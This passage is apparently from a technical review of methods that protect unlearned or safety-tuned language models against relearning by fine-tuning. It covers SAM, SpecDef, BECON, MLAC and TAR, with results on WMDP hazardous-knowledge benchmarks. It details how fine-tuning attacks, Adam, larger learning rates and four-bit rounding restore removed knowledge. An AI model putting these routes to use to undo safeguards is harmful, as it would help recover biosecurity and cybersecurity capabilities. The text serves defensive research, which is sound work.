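| mPLUG-Owl-7B | SARE | 37.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

Without unlearning, the rates were 49.4% for LLaVA and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl. On LLaVA, relearning nearly cancelled EFUF's improvement but hardly affected SARE's. SARE's advantage was smaller on mPLUG-Owl, where relearning raised its rate by 8.5 points and EFUF's by 15.5.

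Despite the extra gradient, a SARE step took only 1.07 times as long as an EFUF step, because training changed a small part of the model and could reuse the processed images. However, the useful range of the radius $\rho$ was narrow. In a separate test on LLaVA, the hallucination rate was 44.0% at $\rho = 0.01$, 29.1% at 0.05 and 29.5% at 0.10, then jumped to 50.2% at 0.15, slightly worse than with no unlearning. At 0.10 the model also became much worse at answering yes-or-no questions about which objects were present.

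These results show that SAM can help outside text-only models, but they don't confirm that flatness is the reason. Fang and colleagues thought measuring sharpness exactly would take too much computation for models of this size, so they used resistance to fine-tuning as a substitute. That makes the explanation circular, since flatness was supposed to explain resistance to fine-tuning. Hallucination is also a tendency in how a model describes things, so a model that stops hallucinating hasn't necessarily lost any facts.

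### What the method assumes about the attacker

One of the four assumptions in SAM's derivation is that the attacker's loss is the negated forget loss. This is reasonable for NPO when the attacker has forget data, because reversing an NPO update amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, apart from the weight on each example. Reversing RMU's loss instead pushes the activations away from a random vector, which could take them in many directions other than back to their original values. This mismatch may be another reason SAM did so little for RMU.

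The attacker's aim matters because SAM doesn't solve the inner problem exactly. It checks only one weight change per step and can miss the dangerous one, even in a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$. Suppose the forget loss is $50a^2 + b^2$, with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.01$. The gradient points along $b$, so SAM shifts $b$ by 0.1 and finds a loss of about 0.012. An attacker who shifted $a$ by the same distance would raise the loss to about 0.5.

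The second assumption, that a straight line describes the loss well within the radius, fails here. The gradient penalty depends on this assumption even more than SAM does. At $d = 0.01$ in the narrow valley, the penalty formula gives a worst loss of 0.105, while the true value is 0.605. SAM uses the straight line only to choose a direction, then computes a real gradient at the shifted weights. This difference between the methods may help explain why NPO + SAM kept a UE of 0.59 after three epochs on WMDP, while the gradient penalty kept only 0.43.

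The third assumption, that the attacker stays within the radius, is the least realistic. Zephyr-7B has about seven billion weights, so a change of length 0.01 spread evenly across them would move each one by about 0.00000012. Many developers fine-tune with Adam or a similar optimiser, which at first moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the top of the range that Fan and colleagues searched for unlearning with NPO, one such step would have a length of about 0.84, more than 80 times the radius.

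A realistic attack can therefore almost immediately move the weights outside the region that SAM protects. The min-max problem gives no guarantee beyond that region, so the robustness on WMDP must come from some wider effect of the training. Enlarging the radius to match real attacks looks impractical, because a radius of just 0.1 damaged utility on MUSE Books.

The last assumption is that flatness makes relearning slow. A flat forget loss has a small gradient, so an attacker who reverses that loss with plain gradient descent starts with small steps. Adam weakens this protection because it divides each gradient by its recent size, so it can take full steps even when the gradient is small. The forget loss can also be flat while the model still stores the knowledge, because NPO's loss hardly changes once a passage is very unlikely.

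Xiao and colleagues offer a simple model of relearning speed. They treat the attacker's loss as a bowl centred on the original weights. If unlearning has moved the weights along a direction with curvature $\kappa$, and the attacker takes $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the share of the displacement that remains is

$$(1 - \eta\kappa)^T \approx e^{-\eta\kappa T}.$$

With $\eta\kappa = 0.1$, about 35% remains after 10 steps and almost nothing after 100. With $\eta\kappa = 0.001$, 90% remains after 100 steps, but less than 0.01% after 10,000. Low curvature therefore slows relearning but doesn't make the forgetting permanent. For this to work, the attacker's loss must have low curvature in the direction that unlearning moved the weights. SAM flattens the forget loss along its own gradient, which may be a different direction. Some other methods maximise sharpness to slow relearning.

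### SAM against longer attacks

Xiao and colleagues gave SAM a harder test on Llama-3.1-8B using RTT, which fine-tunes the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others. On WMDP the attack ran for up to 100 epochs, whereas Fan and colleagues' longest attacks showed the model 60 passages in total. Xiao and colleagues reported the highest average accuracy over any 10-epoch window, so slowing the attack doesn't improve a defence's result if the knowledge returns before the end.

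The table gives percentage accuracy after the attack. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biosecurity without any attack. CIR filters the unlearning gradient, and MLP Breaking disrupts layer outputs.

| Base method | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, with SAM | Biosecurity | Biosecurity, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.0 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 57.1 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 61.9 |
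| RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 49.0 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 33.0 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 47.4 | 58.8 | 48.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 28.5 | 29.7 | 31.4 |

NPO with SAM, the best combination in the shorter tests, gave no protection on cybersecurity, where accuracy recovered to 57.7%, about the original model's score. On biosecurity, SAM lowered the recovered accuracy from 66.7% to 61.9%, but an attacker could still recover nearly all of the original model's knowledge. SAM also gave NPO little protection on *Years*, the collection of dated events, where accuracy after the attack was 63.4% without SAM and 62.9% with it.

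SAM may only have delayed relearning, which would explain why it helped against a short attack but not a long one. The two sets of experiments can't settle this because they also differ in the model, the attack data and the questions. Testing the same models with attacks of many different lengths would settle it.

SAM was more useful in some combinations with other methods. Adding it to MLP Breaking + CIR reduced recovery on cybersecurity from 37.2% to 28.5%, close to guessing, with no loss of MMLU accuracy. This was the lowest figure on that dataset, below the 31.6% that Xiao and colleagues got by adding their own method, MCU, instead of SAM. On biosecurity, however, the same addition raised recovery from 29.7% to 31.4%. Adding SAM to RMU + CIR reduced biosecurity recovery from 47.6% to 33.0%, but also lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.7% to 57.2%.

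Small differences in this table mean little because the test sets were small. They held a fifth of the questions, about 41 on cybersecurity and 29 on biosecurity, so one question is worth 2.4 or 3.4 percentage points respectively. The rise from 29.7% to 31.4% amounts to half a question. The result for MLP Breaking with SAM on cybersecurity is also doubtful, because all five of its figures reappear in the corresponding row for *Years*, so at least one of the rows is probably a copying error.

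The unlearning runs also stopped at different points, because Xiao and colleagues ended each run when the loss on Wikipedia text reached a limit they set separately for each method. In the cybersecurity runs, that loss ended 58% above its original level with NPO but 10% above it with NPO + SAM, although MMLU accuracy was almost the same. SAM might have resisted relearning better if training had continued until the Wikipedia loss rose as much as it did with NPO. Xiao and colleagues conclude that SAM helps inconsistently and often reduces utility, which fits the results for these settings, but a different radius or a longer run might work better.

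## Which shape of the loss slows relearning

SAM is meant to slow relearning by flattening the forget loss around the released weights. Other defences steepen part of the loss for the same purpose. The two approaches can both work only if they act on different losses, at different points or in different directions, so advice to flatten the loss is incomplete unless it specifies the loss, the point and the direction.

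Relearning depends on the shape of the attacker's loss, which is usually the ordinary prediction loss on the forget data. Under gradient ascent, the forget loss is exactly this loss with its sign reversed, but the forget losses of NPO and RMU match it only loosely. An attack starts at the unlearned weights and ends at weights that predict the forget text well, and the attacker's loss can be flat at one end and steep at the other.

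### The end of the attack

Close to the attacker's goal, a quadratic bowl is a reasonable model of the loss. Along one direction with curvature $\kappa$,

$$\ell_a(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,(w - w^*)^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the value at which the knowledge has returned. The gradient is $\kappa(w - w^*)$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (w_t - w^*) - \eta\kappa\,(w_t - w^*) = (1 - \eta\kappa)(w_t - w^*).$$

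Each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta\kappa$, so a fraction $(1 - \eta\kappa)^T$ of the original distance is left after $T$ steps. Xiao and colleagues base their model of relearning speed on this formula.

Low curvature alone may not slow relearning, because the attacker chooses the learning rate $\eta$. If the defender divides every curvature by ten, the attacker can multiply $\eta$ by ten and follow exactly the same path in the same number of steps.

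The steepest direction limits the learning rate. If $\eta\kappa$ is greater than 2, the factor is below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the one before. The attacker therefore has to keep $\eta$ below $2/\kappa_{\max}$, and $1/\kappa_{\max}$ is a common safe choice. Progress in any other direction then depends on how its curvature compares with $\kappa_{\max}$. The condition number is the ratio of the two extremes:

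$$C = \frac{\kappa_{\max}}{\kappa_{\min}}.$$

With $\eta = 1/\kappa_{\max}$, the fraction of the distance left after $T$ steps in the flattest direction is $(1 - 1/C)^T$. For $C = 1000$, about half the distance remains after 700 steps, since $0.999^{700} \approx 0.50$. In the steepest direction, the attacker covers the full distance in one step.

Flattening the wrong direction can help the attacker. If the defender reduces only the largest curvature by a factor of ten, $C$ falls to 100 and the attacker needs 69 steps to cover half the distance in the flattest direction. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to flat landscapes in general, since less curvature allows larger stable learning rates. They leave open whether a more selective reduction in curvature could work.

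A large condition number doesn't guarantee slow relearning either. Take two weights, $a$ and $b$, with an attacker's loss of $\frac{1}{2}(1000a^2 + b^2)$, and suppose unlearning has moved both from 0 to 1, raising the loss to 500.5. One step with $\eta = 0.001$ returns $a$ to 0 and removes 99.9% of the loss, but only reduces $b$ to 0.999. The attacker has then recovered the forgotten facts if they depend on $a$, but has made almost no progress if they depend on $b$. The defender therefore wants the forgetting to lie in directions where the attacker's loss is flat, with high curvature in other directions to limit the learning rate. Xiao and colleagues use similar reasoning in MCU, which aims the forget loss at less prominent directions in the activations.

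### The start of the attack

Gradient ascent pushes the model towards a peak of the attacker's loss, where the loss curves downwards. With curvature $-\kappa$, the same derivation shows that each step of the attack multiplies the distance from the peak by $1 + \eta\kappa$. If the model starts 0.01 from a sharp peak with $\eta\kappa = 0.1$, it is about 1.2 away after 50 steps. On a flat peak with $\eta\kappa = 0.001$, it would be only 0.0105 away. Flatness at the released weights can thus slow the start of an attack, which fits SAM's good results in short tests. Flatness does not directly affect how fast the attack proceeds once the model has left the flat region.

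Rosati and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fit this account. They fine-tuned unlearned models on hazardous biology at several learning rates and recorded how many steps the attack took and the final accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The three unlearned models in this table started between 26% and 28% accuracy.

| Attacker's learning rate | RMU | NPO | NPO + SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
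| 0.000001 | 510 steps (55.8%) | 510 steps (50.6%) | 510 steps (45.6%) |
| 0.000005 | 40 (62.5%) | 66 (61.3%) | 73 (60.5%) |
| 0.000008 | 33 (62.6%) | 46 (61.2%) | 46 (61.7%) |
| 0.00001 | 30 (63.4%) | 40 (61.6%) | 43 (62.6%) |
| 0.00003 | 23 (65.1%) | 46 (63.1%) | 63 (65.1%) |

At the lowest learning rate, where 510 steps was apparently the limit, NPO + SAM recovered five points less than plain NPO. At the three middle rates, the two methods took nearly the same number of steps. The gap of 17 steps at the highest rate is smaller than the variation between runs of plain NPO. SAM would barely slow an attacker who tries a few learning rates.

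### Making the loss steeper on purpose

To slow an attacker who uses gradient descent, Rosati and colleagues choose to raise the largest curvature of the loss. They also consider two alternatives. A defender could place the model in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find. Moving the weights far from the attacker's goal has worked poorly because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks.

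SpecDef raises the curvature of the loss without changing the model's outputs. It selects a few weight matrices, multiplies their largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input in particular directions), and inserts an extra layer beside each matrix to cancel the change. For example, suppose a model has two weights and its output is $u \cdot v \cdot x$, with $u = 1$ and $v = 2$. Changing $v$ to 200 and $u$ to 0.01 leaves every output the same. But a small change to $u$ now has 100 times the effect on the output, and for a squared-error loss the curvature along $u$ is 10,000 times higher. If the curvature is high enough, the only stable learning rates are so small that the updates have no numerical effect.

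An attacker who uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient method can need fewer steps than the basic formula suggests. The number of steps in the method's convergence guarantee grows only with the square root of the curvature, so 100 times the curvature means ten times as many steps.

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences, including SpecDef, and restore fast convergence with only a linear increase in model size. They therefore recommend controlling the speed of convergence to guard against accidental misuse, and say that stopping motivated attackers will require a different kind of defence.

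SpecDef also slows relearning without removing any knowledge, since the altered model computes the same function as before.

### Plateaus and condition numbers

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a defence should both raise the condition number and put the model on a plateau, a region where the attacker's gradient is small. They use "immunisation" to mean making a model hard to fine-tune towards one task while leaving it useful for others.

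They criticise earlier work for relying on an upper bound. For a bowl-shaped loss, theory guarantees that the squared distance to the minimum falls at least as fast as $(1 - 1/C)^T$. A large $C$ weakens this guarantee, but the attacker may still converge much faster, as with weight $a$ in the example above.

A defender needs a lower bound on the loss that remains. For $C > 2$ and learning rates between $1/(C\kappa_{\max})$ and $2/\kappa_{\max}$, Nguyen and colleagues derive

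$$\ell_a(\theta_{t+1}) - \ell_a^* \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{C}\Big)^{3(t+1)}\big(\ell_a(\theta_0) - \ell_a^*\big) \;-\; s \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{C}\Big)^{3(t-i)} \lVert \nabla \ell_a(\theta_i) \rVert^2,$$

where $\ell_a^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $s = \big(\eta - \frac{1}{C\kappa_{\max}}\big)\big(1 - \frac{1}{C^2}\big)$. A large condition number keeps the first term high for many steps. Small gradients keep the subtracted sum low. Raising $C$ alone isn't enough, because large gradients can cancel the first term.

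In a bowl with a very flat direction, the gradient can be small even when the attacker is still far from the goal. The gradient's squared length must be at least $2\kappa_{\min}$ times the remaining loss. If that loss is 2 and $\kappa_{\min}$ is 1, the gradient has a length of at least 2. If $\kappa_{\min}$ is 0.001, the length can be as small as 0.06. The flat directions that raise the condition number therefore also make a high plateau possible.

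The proof assumes gradient descent on the whole dataset and a loss that is bowl-shaped everywhere. It also sums the gradients along the attacker's entire path, but training can make them small only near the released weights. The theorem helps explain the design but doesn't guarantee that a trained language model will resist relearning.

### How BECON works

Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm, BECON, adds three terms to whatever loss the developer already uses. With NPO for unlearning, the objective is

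$$\ell_f + \gamma\,\ell_r + \lambda_1 P + \lambda_2 \min_k \lVert g_k \rVert^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \lVert g_k \rVert^2.$$

The plateau term, $P$, measures how much one short step by the attacker would reduce the attacker's loss:

$$P = \ell_a(\theta) - \ell_a(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_a(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \ell_a(\theta) \rVert}.$$

For a small radius this is approximately $\rho\,\lVert \nabla \ell_a(\theta) \rVert$, so lowering $P$ shrinks the gradient. BECON also gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most.

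The last two terms are meant to raise the condition number. Nobody can compute all the curvatures of a language model, so BECON splits each batch into groups, computes the gradient $g_k$ of each group and uses its squared length as an indicator of curvature that takes little compute. It lowers the smallest squared length and raises the largest. In the unlearning experiment, each batch had four examples in groups of two, so the smallest and largest values came from just two gradients, a crude sample of a spectrum with billions of values. Nguyen and colleagues checked the real condition number for one small component of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it rose as intended.

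The plateau term is closely related to SAM. With gradient ascent as the forget loss, SAM's shifted weights are $\theta'$, and it updates with the gradient $-\nabla \ell_a(\theta')$. Plain gradient ascent uses $-\nabla \ell_a(\theta)$, and the plateau term adds $\lambda_1\big(\nabla \ell_a(\theta) - \nabla \ell_a(\theta')\big)$. If $\lambda_1 = 1$ and all examples count equally, these two gradients sum to SAM's gradient.

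SAM and BECON differ when used with NPO. SAM flattens NPO's loss, which can be flat while the attacker's loss remains steep, whereas BECON's plateau term acts directly on the attacker's loss.

### BECON on WMDP

Nguyen and colleagues tested NPO with and without BECON on Zephyr-7B and the biosecurity part of WMDP. Their report has no SAM baseline for this test, so the natural comparison is with Fan and colleagues' results. Both teams used the same model and questions, attacked with up to 60 forget-set examples, and chose a radius of 0.01. The table shows unlearning effectiveness (UE). The original model scored about 0.35, and random guessing gives 0.75.

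| Experiment | Method | UE before attack | After 3 epochs | After 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | NPO | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Fan and colleagues | NPO + SAM | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | NPO | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | NPO + BECON | about 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Plain NPO scores the same in both experiments before the attack and after 60 examples, which suggests those columns are roughly comparable. In the 60-example column, the attack reversed about a quarter of the forgetting with BECON, about three-quarters with SAM and nearly all with NPO alone. The three-epoch columns don't match, because plain NPO kept a UE of 0.49 in one experiment and 0.37 in the other. Nguyen and colleagues also unlearned for 250 steps, while Fan and colleagues used at most 150. BECON probably resists this attack better than SAM, but confirming this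 would require testing both in the same set-up.

The attack was also very short. It updated the weights once every four examples, so a single pass over 60 examples took 15 updates. At the same learning rate, plain NPO resisted relearning for 40 steps in Rosati and colleagues' tests on a different model.

A more serious gap is that Nguyen and colleagues report no MMLU accuracy or other measure of general ability for the unlearned models. Ataee and Triantafillou show that a partly collapsed model can also keep a high UE under attack, so the figure of 0.64 is hard to interpret. In a separate experiment on refusing harmful requests, BECON lowered Llama-2-7B's MMLU accuracy only from 45.7% to 45.1%, but its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%. These results are reassuring about the method in general, but they come from a different model and training objective.

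The refusal experiments also tested much larger attacks. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on harmful answers and measured the percentage of its replies to malicious prompts that a classifier judged harmful. This was 1.0% after five epochs, 3.4% after ten, 27.5% after twenty and 50.2% after fifty. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 had a similar effect, increasing the percentage from 1.0% to 34.3%. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

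The contribution of the condition-number terms is unclear. In an experiment where a fifth of a customer's fine-tuning data was harmful, the harmful score was 23.9% with no defence, 20.1% with only these terms, 10.4% with only the plateau term and 3.7% with both. In the larger attacks, however, BECON did slightly worse at five of the six attack lengths than Booster, an earlier method that relies on a term much like the plateau term and has no condition-number terms. On this evidence, the plateau term provides most of the protection, and the condition-number terms add to it only in some settings.

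### Measuring relearning by its delay

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* turns the speed of relearning into a score. Relearning convergence delay (RCD) adds up the excess loss over an attack of $K$ steps:

$$\mathrm{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \big(\ell_a(\theta_t) - \ell_a^*\big).$$

An unlearned model that starts with an excess loss of 2 and halves it at every step scores about 4. If the excess shrinks by only 0.1% per step, the score approaches 2,000. For gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/\kappa_{\max}$ on a bowl-shaped loss, the paper proves that

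$$\mathrm{RCD} \le C\,\big(\ell_a(\theta_0) - \ell_a^*\big).$$

The bound follows from a geometric series, because each step removes at least a fraction $1/C$ of the excess. A higher starting loss or a higher condition number raises the bound, so either might increase the delay. But as Nguyen and colleagues pointed out, raising an upper bound allows a longer delay without guaranteeing one.

RCD also depends on the starting loss, which can make it misleading. If two models recover at the same rate, the one with the higher starting loss gets the higher RCD. In tests on image classifiers, an existing method called SalUn achieved a high delay but badly damaged the model. On one task, the model's accuracy on retained images was 57%, compared with 93% for a retrained model.

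The paper's own method combines gradient ascent with noise. At each step it shrinks the weights slightly and mixes in random values like those a new network starts with, while ordinary training on retain data repairs the damage. The reasoning is that condition numbers are high in untrained networks and fall during training, so moving the weights partway back towards a random start should raise them. On the image classifiers, where the attack used plain gradient descent, the method substantially delayed relearning while keeping accuracy close to a retrained model's.

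The result reversed when the attacker used Adam. In this test, researchers added the gradient ascent and noise to two existing methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then fine-tuned the models to produce nudity again.

| Base method | RCD alone | RCD with noise | RCD with gradient ascent and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 538.0 | 524.1 | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 530.4 | 525.4 | 506.5 |

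The additions designed to lengthen the delay shortened it by about 4%. The paper attributes this to Adam's dynamics, but the comparison can't isolate the optimiser's effect because the gradient-descent tests used image classifiers and a different task. The additions also made the generator's ordinary images considerably better, and a model that produces better images may learn faster.

### Why Adam threatens these defences

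The choice of optimiser probably still affects relearning speed, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. In the example with curvatures of 1,000 and 1, gradient descent needs about 700 steps to bring $b$ halfway back. Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 initially moves both $a$ and $b$ by about 0.01 per step, so $b$ covers the whole distance in roughly 100 steps, and the condition number of 1,000 has almost no effect. The same rescaling makes a plateau or SAM's flat loss less effective at slowing relearning.

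Adam rescales each weight separately, so its correction works best when steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. In a language model, most directions combine many weights, so the correction is only partial. Adam also enlarges the noise in small gradients, so many of its steps go the wrong way when the consistent part of the gradient is much smaller than the variation between batches.

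This may be why BECON offered some protection against AdamW, a common version of Adam, which Nguyen and colleagues used for their harmful fine-tuning attacks. The protection lasted only while the learning rate and number of epochs were small. Optimisers such as Sophia estimate curvature directly and adjust for it, but Rosati and colleagues argue that a large enough increase in curvature can still affect them because those estimates contain errors. A test that uses only plain gradient descent will still overstate how difficult relearning would be for most attackers.

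### Sharpness on the forget set

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) appears to contradict the case for a flat forget loss. It recommends SAM for the retain data and the reverse, maximising sharpness, for the forget data.

Their theory concerns a small two-layer image classifier. In each image, one patch carries a signal shared by the whole class, and the other patches contain random noise. The network can learn the signal, which helps it classify new images, or memorise the noise, which identifies one particular image. Earlier work proved that SAM suppresses this memorisation. Tang and Khanna show that when training also includes gradient ascent on the forget images, SAM suppresses memorisation only for the retain images. On the forget images, it fits the noise about as much as ordinary gradient descent does.

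They also calculate how much weight the retain loss needs. With weight $\alpha$ on the retain loss and $1 - \alpha$ on the forget loss, their guarantees require $\alpha$ to be at least the retain set's share of the data, which is 0.9 when the developer wants to forget a tenth of the images. SAM learns the shared signal more efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, so it can use a smaller $\alpha$, which leaves more weight for forgetting.

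This led to Sharp MinMax, which divides the model into two parts. One part learns the retain data with SAM, while the other maximises sharpness on the forget data so that it deliberately overfits as it forgets. The idea is that forgetting one photograph of a dog should change the model's response to that photograph but not to other dogs, and an overfitted change is more specific than a smooth one.

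Tang and Khanna experimented on two labelled image datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with forget sets that ranged from lightly to heavily memorised. Sharp MinMax did best, especially on heavily memorised images. Their main measures were accuracy, the overlap between the model's internal features for retained and forgotten images, and resistance to membership inference, in which an outsider tries to work out whether an image was in the training set.

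None of these measures shows how quickly fine-tuning would restore the forgotten images. Tang and Khanna ask how to forget particular examples precisely in a model whose weights stay fixed, while Fan and colleagues ask how to preserve forgetting after the weights change. Their findings don't contradict each other, and SAM on the retain data suits both purposes. But their recommendations for the forget data conflict if a developer plans to release the weights. The argument about peaks implies that an attacker should be able to leave a sharp solution quickly.

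### Rounding the weights

Quantisation tests fragility of this kind without any attacker. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory, which means rounding each weight to one of a few values. With $N$ bits, a simple scheme rounds a block of weights to multiples of

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1} - 1}.$$

If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, four-bit rounding gives a spacing of 0.1, so 0.23 becomes 0.2 and 0.26 becomes 0.3.

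*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearned models on MUSE News kept about 13% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision, but about 54% after four-bit rounding. Rounding adds no information about BBC news, so the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights. This is clearer evidence that unlearning hid the knowledge than most relearning attacks can give.

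They attribute the recovery to sharpness. When they plotted the losses around an unlearned model, the forget loss rose steeply on all sides, while the retain loss was much flatter. To counter this, they find the weights for which the forget loss is much more sharply curved than the retain loss, and round those weights during unlearning so that training has to find a solution that survives the rounding. They also update only the layers that affect forgetting most. The table shows scores on MUSE News for two methods that include a retain loss.

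| Method | Precision | Verbatim memory | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Full | 0.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 4-bit | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent + Wang and colleagues' method | 4-bit | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| NPO | Full | 0.3 | 46.1 | 38.6 |
| NPO | 4-bit | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| NPO + Wang and colleagues' method | 4-bit | 21.8 | 34.3 | 37.2 |

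The method kept most of the forgotten knowledge from returning but was much less effective for verbatim memory, which still rose from zero to 21.1 when the method was used with gradient ascent.

Sharpness may not be the whole explanation. Rounding the unprotected models also raised retained knowledge, by 13.5 points with gradient ascent and 9.6 with NPO, which a sharp forget loss would not account for. Rounding may simply have partly restored the original model. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.21, both values round to 0.2 and the change disappears. Rounding could easily erase unlearning made of many tiny changes, whatever the curvature, so a developer could protect against it by making fewer, larger changes as well as by flattening the loss.

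Resistance to rounding is also a lower standard than resistance to relearning. Rounding changes each weight once, by at most half the spacing between allowed values, and the change isn't aimed at restoring the removed knowledge. An attacker who fine-tunes the model can keep moving the weights in a direction chosen to restore it.

### Models that were flat before unlearning

Flatness might also help if the model has it before unlearning begins. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) studied this using grokking, in which a network memorises its training data, performs poorly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly improves after much more training. Liang and Li applied the same unlearning methods to a checkpoint from before this improvement and one from after it.

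Liang and Li ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. They chose two classes and tried to make the model forget between 15% and 50% of the images in them. With a method called SCRUB and a small convolutional network, accuracy on the forgotten images fell to 25.1% when unlearning started from the earlier checkpoint and to 3.7% when it started from the grokked one. Grokked models also kept more accuracy on the other images, and their results varied less between runs. Liang and Li found similar advantages for a language model on a task modelled on TOFU.

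Some of the benefit came from a better starting model. For one network, test accuracy before any unlearning was 80.7% at the grokked checkpoint and 73.7% at the earlier one. Very low accuracy on the forgotten images is also a questionable target. A model trained without 15% of the images in a class would still recognise most of them because it learned from the other 85%, so a score of 3.7% probably means that unlearning suppressed them more than retraining would.

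Liang and Li link the advantage of grokked models to a flatter loss and to gradients for forget and retain data that point in less similar directions. An update that removes one set therefore interferes less with the other. Grokking takes five to six times as much training. Training with SAM instead gave only some of the benefit, so the separation between the two gradients may matter as well as flatness. Separate gradients make forgetting more selective, but they don't by themselves stop an attacker with forget data from using its gradient to relearn what was removed.

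## Training against a simulated fine-tuning attacker

Flatness, plateaus and condition numbers only indirectly measure how much knowledge returns when somebody fine-tunes the model. A more direct defence simulates this fine-tuning during training, measures the forget loss afterwards, and adjusts the released weights to lower it. The inner problem is then a whole training run instead of one small weight change. The main difficulty is working out how a change in the released weights would alter the result of that run.

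### Meta-learned censoring

The approach goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted developers to be able to publish a model that is useful for intended tasks but no help to someone who fine-tunes it for a harmful one. Their reference point was a network with random weights. If the attacker does no better with the published model than with a random one, pretraining has given the attacker nothing. For $n$ harmful examples $D_n$, they measure

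$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} M\big(a(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} M\big(a(\theta_{\mathrm{rand}}, D_n)\big),$$

where $M$ is performance on the harmful task and $\mathcal{A}$ holds the attacks within the budget. The defender wants $\mathcal{E}_n$ to be zero or less. This is a demanding target, because a random network lacks even the general knowledge that a model trained without the forget set would have.

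Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), adapts MAML, a technique that Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. MAML looks for weights from which a few training steps succeed on many tasks. MLAC looks for weights from which they fail on one. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy the model, attach an output layer for the harmful task and train the copy for $K$ steps.
2. Measure the copy's harmful-task loss after each step and take the average.
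3. Adjust the attacker's output layer and learning rate to lower this average, which makes the next attack stronger.
4. Adjust the published weights to raise the average while keeping the loss on the desired task low.

Raising the attacker's loss is not enough when there are only two possible answers. A model that is always confidently wrong has a very high loss, but anyone can recover the right answers by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker rescale or flip the outputs before measuring the loss.

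They tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The model had to remain able to identify a person's profession but become useless for identifying gender. They replaced the pronouns with neutral ones because otherwise even a network with random weights learned to identify gender from ten examples. The attacker could try 50 combinations of settings. After MLAC, fine-tuning the model to identify gender worked about as well as starting from random weights, whatever the number of examples. An older method, equivalent to MLAC with $K = 0$ and no rescaling, had no apparent effect after the attacker fine-tuned the model.

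Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps during training was enough for the model to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. But the attacker had few examples, and training on them for longer adds no new information, so resisting 1,000 steps is weaker evidence of lasting protection than it seems.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), solves

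$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta).$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the model after attack $a$, and $\ell_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the forget loss that TAR applies to it. The defender averages this loss over a chosen set of attacks, whereas in the general bilevel problem the defender optimises against the attacker's best response. A single successful attack can therefore have little effect on TAR's objective.

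Training begins with an initial safeguard called Random Mapping. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model's activations on forget text to point along these vectors. RMU uses one random vector at one layer, while Random Mapping does this at every layer. The second stage repeats the following round 750 times:

1. Sample an attack and run it on the current model for 64 steps. The biosecurity attacks use one of two collections of forget data, or retain data followed by forget data, at one of two learning rates.
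2. Compute $\ell_{\mathrm{TR}}$ on forget text that the attack did not use, at several points along the attack.
3. Return to the weights from before the attack and compute the retain loss, which combines the ordinary prediction loss with a penalty on changes to the activations.
4. Add the two gradients and update the weights.

Measuring the loss at several points during a run saves computation. If the defender measures it every four steps, one 64-step run gives the results of 16 attacks of different lengths.

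For hazardous knowledge, $\ell_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the negative entropy of the model's predictions, which is lowest when every token is equally likely. The attacker minimises ordinary prediction loss, so the two losses are not exact opposites. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried making them opposites, as MLAC does, but the attacker's loss then rose sharply in the first few steps of each attack and was low again later.

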